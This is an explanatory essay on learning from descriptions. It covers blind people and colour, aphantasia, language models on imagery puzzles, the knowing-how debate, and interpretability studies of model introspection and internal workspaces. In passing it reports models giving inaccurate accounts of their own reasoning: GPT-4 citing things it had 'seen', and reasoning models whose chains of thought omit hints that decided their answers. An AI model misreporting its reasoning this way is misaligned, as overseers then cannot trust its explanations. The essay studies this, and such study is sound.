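John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding what yellow is. Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted in the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), calls this a common intuition. On this view, blind people could know such isolated facts but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

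Her group tested the idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021). The study involved 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, according to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). Blind participants were less sure of particular colours, but they agreed with sighted participants about how colours vary. For example, they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour while two cars may well differ, and they could explain why.

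The same laboratory later examined how blind people reach such conclusions. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects were divided into 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helps only one object do its job, in this case the fairy-tale book. The table shows how closely the estimates agreed, where 1 means the rankings matched perfectly and 0 means they did not agree at all.

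| Comparison | All objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

(The first column averages the correlations for individual people and the second compares group averages, so only figures within a column are comparable.)

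Blind people's estimates correlated closely (0.82) with a separate group's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours. When asked about the fairy-tale book, one blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant referred to the books at home. Blind people seem to have worked out their answers from each object's purpose, a method that also works for objects nobody has described to them.

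GPT-4 gave more colours to the same kinds of objects, but its agreement with sighted people on the differences within pairs was too weak to distinguish from zero. It also justified its estimate for instruction manuals by referring to most of those it had "seen", although it had never seen anything. Sighted people wrote most of the explanations in its training text, so its explanation resembles theirs and is poor evidence of how it arrived at the estimate.

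Blind people's visual knowledge has gaps too. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier studies in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour unprompted when asked to sort the foods into groups. Similarly, some models can recite a description without acting on it.

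Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language apparently conveys even this odd association, though not at full strength.

### Solving image problems without images

Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they report no conscious mental images. Many of them heard about mental images for years without developing any, and thought "picture a beach" was a figure of speech until they learned that other people really do see something.

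People with aphantasia can still do many of the tasks that seem to require mental images. In a mental rotation test, people decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) found that people with aphantasia were slower at this than others but more accurate, and linked the difference to the strategies participants used. In a drawing study by Bainbridge and colleagues (2021), people with aphantasia remembered fewer of the objects in a scene than other people did, but placed them just as accurately.

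*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) notes that people with aphantasia tend to describe their strategies as verbal. Such reports are weak evidence, because people often misjudge how they reach an answer. The slower responses and the pattern of missing details are better evidence that something about the process differs, but they don't show what the other process is. People with aphantasia might use words, a sense of where things are without any picture of what they look like, or images that never become conscious. Morales has defended the last possibility elsewhere.

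### An umbrella made of letters

McCarty and Morales gave language models a task that psychologists had thought people could solve only with mental pictures. In an example from 1989, participants imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. Most people who form the image recognise an umbrella.

This puzzle can be solved with words alone. A D has a straight edge on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left moves the curve to the top and the straight edge to the bottom, which makes a dome. The J underneath is a stick with a hook at its lower end, so the two together look like an umbrella. A model that has learned the shapes of letters from text could write these steps without forming a picture.

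The study used 12 such problems from the earlier research and 48 new ones. One hundred people each heard 15 of them and were not allowed to draw. Online volunteers and the two researchers rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a picture of the intended result.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
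| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (text only) | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales conclude that all of the first four surpassed people. For o3, however, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 0.0067, above the 0.0028 threshold they set after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other three results were well below that threshold.

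GPT-5 beat the average person only when it could reason at length. With minimal reasoning, it did much worse than people. The comparison favours the models because they could in effect make notes, whereas people had to keep every step in their heads. The gain from longer reasoning also fits the idea that the task needs several steps in sequence, which a model can carry out in writing. o3 did worse when it generated pictures, perhaps because image generators are poor at combining parts in the right positions.

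The study doesn't show that text alone taught the models to do this. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all accept images as input, so their training included images. McCarty and Morales propose that visual training may have left information in a form that language can use. The text-only models in the study, including DeepSeek R1, did poorly, but so did Qwen 3 VL, which had trained on images. These open models may have been weaker in general.

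One human participant with the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images ranked fifth out of 100 on the task. Four of the seven people with the most vivid images ranked 77th or lower. Across the whole group, people with more vivid images did no better. A single person with aphantasia can't establish much, but the results cast doubt on whether the task requires conscious images.

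*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) gives a less favourable view of models' abilities. It cites work from 2025 in which even the newest reasoning models did badly at visual tasks that people find trivial, such as rotating objects in three dimensions, and argues that models lack a separate component for forming and manipulating images. The two findings are compatible because a letter is easier to describe than an irregular solid. Its parts are few and have names, so a sentence can record the result of each turn.

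In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott explains why verbal tests can't settle whether a model lacks a non-verbal faculty. To test a text-only model, researchers have to put the task into words and accept an answer in words. If they can, there may be a solution that a model could learn from words. Failure may then mean only that the model hasn't learned that solution, and success doesn't show that the model solves the task as people do. The same reasoning applies to the imitation game, where a colour-blind person who answers every question correctly might still mistake a red sock for a brown one.

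### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the standard distinction between these two kinds of knowledge in a 1945 lecture and developed it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another rule, the person would never get started, so at some point people must be able to act without consulting a rule.

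In the lecture, Ryle adapted a story by Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a statement that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and further statements don't help. Similarly, Ryle argued that a boy who could only recite the rules of chess wouldn't know how to play, and that another boy might learn by watching, without ever hearing the rules.

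On Ryle's view, a description can guide a learner who can already apply it, but it can't supply the ability to apply descriptions. Similarly, training a model on the definition of a new procedure helps only if the model can already use definitions.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the distinction in "Knowing How" (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Knowing where to buy a newspaper means knowing, of some place, that one can buy a newspaper there. In the same way, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They answered the regress by denying that people have to consult what they know before acting on it. Someone who turns a doorknob knows that this opens the door and acts on that knowledge without stopping to think about it.

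Stanley and Williamson's account also doesn't imply that descriptions are enough to teach someone to ride a bicycle. Someone who points at a cyclist and says "that is a way to ride" can tell a beginner the relevant fact, and the beginner still won't know how to ride. So Stanley and Williamson add the condition that the rider must grasp the fact in what they call a practical way. Critics complain that this condition brings back Ryle's distinction under another name.

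Stanley and Williamson also distinguished knowing how to do something from being able to do it. A pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but can't. A model that reliably tracks the cups in writing is in a somewhat similar position when it has to answer immediately, because it has lost the means of using what it learned.

### Mary leaves the room

In a thought experiment from Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees red, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts. He later changed his mind, but the case remains the standard example of the limits of learning from descriptions.

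If Jackson's original conclusion is right, Mary's books left out a fact that no text of that kind could contain. Laurence Nemirow argued instead that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine it. In "What Experience Teaches" (1988), David Lewis added remembering and recognising to the abilities Mary gains. On this view, her books left out no facts, and her lessons failed because she lacked abilities rather than information. Lewis allowed that she might in principle gain the same abilities without seeing red, for instance through the right brain surgery.

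Lewis's and Nemirow's replies to the Mary case are hard to combine with Stanley and Williamson's theory, because if knowing how to imagine red is knowing a fact, Mary has learned a fact. Aphantasia raises another difficulty, since someone who has it presumably knows what red is like while looking at a ripe tomato, even if they can't imagine the colour a minute later. Lewis could reply that they can still recognise red when they see it again, but then imagining matters less than Nemirow thought.

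Lewis and Nemirow's account is more useful for the cup game. A one-sentence rule specifies every move, so a network that fails lacks an ability rather than a further fact about the cups. Changing its weights directly, like Lewis's imagined operation, could give it that ability, but only if suitable weights exist.

### Where the comparison breaks

Mary also differs from such a network because her eyes and brain can already process colour, so she needs only one look at something red to learn what red looks like. Someone born blind lacks visual input but can reason about colour as well as about anything else. A blind person can judge how colourful a fairy-tale book is from a few facts and an ordinary inference about what children like. Blindness doesn't limit how many steps that inference can take, and a blind person could follow the five cups by touch. A blind person is therefore more like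 a text-only model than like a network with too few layers.

People also learn from much more than descriptions. Collins spent years asking physicists questions, making mistakes and hearing their corrections, and his brain changed as he did so. He had cited the fluent speech of Madeleine, a blind and severely disabled woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as evidence that people can learn a way of life through language. Ribeiro and Lima object that she also took part in conversations, asked for things and had people look after her. Collins and Evans reply that she still understood much that her body had never let her do. That seems right, but neither she nor Collins learned by reading alone. Their experience resembles training with practice and feedback more than pretraining on descriptions.

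People with aphantasia may not lack the process at all. If they solve these tasks with unconscious images, they use the usual process without noticing it. They also see normally, so they have had a lifetime of practice with shapes and positions. Their success shows that some tasks don't require conscious images, but it doesn't show that language can replace vision.

Mental arithmetic is a better human parallel for limited depth. Most adults can explain long multiplication, but hardly any can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. They have seen numbers all their lives and understand every step, but they can't keep all the intermediate results in mind, so they need pencil and paper rather than another explanation.

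## How can one tell whether a model runs a process or only describes it?

Anyone who claims to multiply eight-digit numbers in their head can prove it by doing a few without paper. A language model's correct answer is weaker evidence that the model ran a particular process, because it may have used a different one. Testers can compare the model's behaviour with people's, ask it how it reached the answer, or change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

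### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it. In one experiment, people repeatedly pick one of two slot machines, and the text gives the instructions followed by each choice and its payout.

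The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average $-\log p$, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56%), and the best specialised models from cognitive science 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the story in a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a slot-machine task had three options instead of two.

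A harder test lets the model play by itself, so that each prediction builds on the model's own earlier choices. In a slot-machine task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

These results show that Centaur closely approximates the function that relates an experiment to people's choices, but not whether it does so by a human process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that assessing such a model requires carefully examining its training data.

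Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and removed information that anyone would need to do them. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had only the choices.

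A list of choices can be informative because people have habits, such as repeating their last choice or switching. The experiment shows that a model can predict choices better than established theories of a task without being given a description of the task. It doesn't show that Centaur ignores the description when it has one, because its predictions were significantly better with the original text in every comparison. The false instruction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood it to answer "J" every time, but Centaur had learned to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions. If the text shows participants pressing both keys, a good predictor shouldn't expect them to follow the instruction.

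Other critics looked for tasks on which people do badly. O'Grady (2025) reports objections in *Science* that Centaur recalls more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found similar differences in their own tests, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A person has to hold the digits in memory, whereas a transformer can retrieve them from its input through attention. The two processes give the same answers for short lists, so only longer lists can distinguish them.

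### Asking the model

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have pointed out that asking AI systems about their feelings is problematic because a system trained on people's accounts of their inner lives will produce similar accounts whether or not they are true of it. The same applies to accounts of reasoning, such as Claude's claim that it had carried the one.

A model's chain of thought can omit what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion about the right option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

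Adopting a suggested answer takes few steps, so a network can probably do it within one forward pass while its chain of thought describes something else. The chain is better evidence of the process when the problem, such as a long cup game, takes more steps than one pass allows, though even then it may include steps that didn't affect the answer.

### Planting a concept

People often describe introspection, the observation of one's own thoughts, in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that these descriptions teach a model how to act like an introspective agent even if it isn't one. To tell the difference, he put a known concept into the network and asked the model whether it noticed anything. His employer, Anthropic, had announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025).

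Lindsey first recorded the network's activity *h(w)* as the model was about to answer "Tell me about *w*", for a word *w* such as "dust". He subtracted the average activity for other words and added the difference to the network during a later conversation:

$$v_w = h(w) - \text{mean}_{w'}\, h(w'), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_w$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer from its own text that something had made it think of dust.

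Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. (With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations for the model's reports. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. They also worked about as well when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it chose if it had detected nothing, so a tendency to mention the injected concept doesn't explain the reports. But when the prompt didn't explain injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

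Detecting a disturbance is easier than identifying it. At higher strengths, random vectors that stood for no known concept produced reports of an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection results in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This suggests that a mechanism registers something unusual and that the model often guesses the concept's name.

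Whether this is introspection depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They count it as introspection when a model infers from a sentence it has written whether its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens) is high or low. Lindsey's stricter definition excludes inferences from the model's own output and requires the network to represent that it is in a certain state before it reports this. He concedes that he has only indirect evidence for such a representation.

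On either definition, a correct report of "dust" that depends on the injection is much better evidence than a fluent description of looking inward. An answer of "apple" misidentifies the concept, even if the model is correct that there was a disturbance.

The pretrained models in Lindsey's study, which had no later training, fairly often claimed to detect injections when there were none, and were no more likely to do so when there were. They had trained on a lot of text about introspection, so they could write such reports, but the reports contained no information about the injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found that detection was strongest in models that had been further trained to act as an assistant. It concludes that this training mostly elicits the ability. The pretrained networks may already have contained the necessary signal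 without using it in their answers.

This doesn't make a model's account of its own calculations trustworthy. An injected concept is a single strong signal, but a model explaining how it did addition would have to describe several steps and how they fit together.

### A workspace without loops

Some processes seem impossible for a transformer because it lacks the connections that carry them out in the brain. For example, global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, proposes that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace. All the processors can then use that information, which lets people talk about it and reason with it. Loops between brain regions are thought to sustain the workspace, but in a transformer's forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers.

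Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, nevertheless report that several of Anthropic's Claude models have something with many of the same functions. They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a certain word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

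The Jacobian lens computes the average effect, over 1,000 texts, that a small change in layer ℓ at position *t* has on the last layer at the same or a later position *t′*. Combining this average with the network's final step, which scores every possible token, gives each token a direction in layer ℓ. The lens then lists the tokens whose directions best match the network's current activity.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for the "ant" component and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

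The direction for "spider" might have contained part of the answer "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept worked in earlier layers, which suggests that the network used the concept before it had the answer. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the strongest number the lens showed was 21, then 42, then 49 in later layers. This is good evidence that the network was calculating in steps rather than recalling the final answer.

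Other experiments separated the information a model uses from the information it can report. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When Claude only had to continue the text, the numbers did not appear, and the same replacement did not change where the lines ended. A tester who relied on what the model can report would miss the process that places the line breaks.

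The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest components at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the highest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on school word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text instead.

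### Is it really a workspace?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments that Anthropic invited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, regard the finding as a landmark but point to differences from the brain. The first draft didn't show what they call ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Later experiments with ambiguous words showed something similar to ignition, as the middle layers settled on one of two meanings. A transformer also largely lacks activity that sustains itself through loops, though Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers and the repeated writing of tokens might partly take its place.

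Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish several claims that "workspace" can cover. They find strong evidence that the network can report and reason with some of its internal representations in a way it can't with others. They are less sure that these representations form a unified system, because separate mechanisms might produce the same results. They note that the study doesn't show that the network has the specialised modules that a workspace connects in the original theory.

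Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and is convinced that the network stores intermediate results in this way. But he stresses that the lens shows which variables a network holds and little about how it computes them. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss concepts that span several tokens.

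Whether an architecture can run a process depends on how one defines the process. For example, if a workspace must have loops, a forward pass doesn't contain one, and no experiment on its outputs will change that. If a workspace is whatever makes selected information available for many uses, a network can apparently provide one by passing information up through its layers, and one can't rule this out from a diagram of the connections.

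The finding doesn't weaken the proofs about shallow circuits, which cover every setting of the weights, including those that produce this workspace.

### Testing a model on the five cups

The same ideas give a test for a model that can recite the rule of the cup game. The tester uses new random games and runs each test twice, once with the model answering at once and once with it writing the order after every move. If a model can't apply even a single move, it lacks the basic step, and the later tests would reveal little.

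One test is to keep doubling the number of moves in the cup game until the model's accuracy collapses. If the network tracks the cups move by move within its layers, a version with twice as many layers should handle about twice as many moves. If it combines moves in pairs, each extra round of combination should double the number of moves it can handle. In the small networks of He and colleagues, that number grew faster than the number of layers. If the model instead writes out the order of the cups as it goes, accuracy should decline only as fast as copying errors build up.

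A model's errors can help show which process it runs. The correct result of the four-move game is A E D C B. A model that tracked the cups but missed one move would answer B E D A C if it missed move 1, C E D B A if it missed move 3, or A B E C D if it missed move 2 or move 4. A model that combined moves 1 and 2, and moves 3 and 4, but lost one of these pairs would answer B C E A D or C A E B D. Picking at random from the 59 available wrong orders would produce one of the first three answers about 5% of the time and one of the other two about 3% of the time. One mistake proves nothing, but a clear excess of either kind over hundreds of games would point to the corresponding process. Networks can also fail in messier ways, so the absence of a pattern is weaker evidence.

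**A tester can alter an intermediate state** in the written version. After move 3 the order is A B E C D. The tester changes this line to B E A C D and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the line, move 4 gives B A D C E. If it still answers A E D C B, it either didn't use the line or corrected it, and the text after the change may show which. Erasing the chain can show only that accuracy falls, but with this edit the tester can predict the specific wrong answer that a model relying on the line would give. The edit is also more informative than checking whether a chain looks valid, since the maze models gave correct paths after invalid traces.

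When the model answers at once, the tester has to make the change inside the network. The Jacobian lens is poorly suited to this because an order of five cups usually takes several tokens. A classifier trained to read the order from the network's activity, like the one used on Leela, could show which activity to change. If the network works move by move, replacing the order after move 3 should again give B A D C E. If it combines moves in pairs, the order after move 3 does not affect the result, even if the classifier can find it. The tester should then replace the combined effect of moves 3 and 4 with the effect of the same moves in reverse order, which should give E B D C A.

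A random guess would match the predicted order one time in 60, so three matches in ten trials would happen by luck about once in 2,000 experiments. The tester also needs to make random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance tends to produce that order.

| Hypothesis | Longer games | Typical errors | Altered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only recites the rule | About 1 in 60 right, even for short games | Unrelated to the moves | No predictable change |
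| It uses stored answers or rough rules | Accuracy falls as games differ more from training | Orders that were common in training, or partly right | No consistent change |
| It combines moves in pairs | Each extra round doubles the distance | As if a pair of moves were missing | Answer follows the altered combination |
| It tracks each move within its layers | Distance grows in proportion to the layers | As if one move were missing | Answer follows the altered order |
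| It tracks each move in writing | Accuracy falls slowly as copying errors build up | One wrong line, then correct steps from it | Answer follows the edited line |

The same model may fit different rows under different conditions. For example, it may combine moves when it answers immediately but track them one by one when it writes out its steps.

A model could fail all these tests because of its training rather than its architecture. To find out which, the tester could train the same network further with the correct order after every move. If it then follows longer games, the original training was the obstacle. If further training stops helping and only adding layers lets it follow longer games, the number of layers is more likely the limit.
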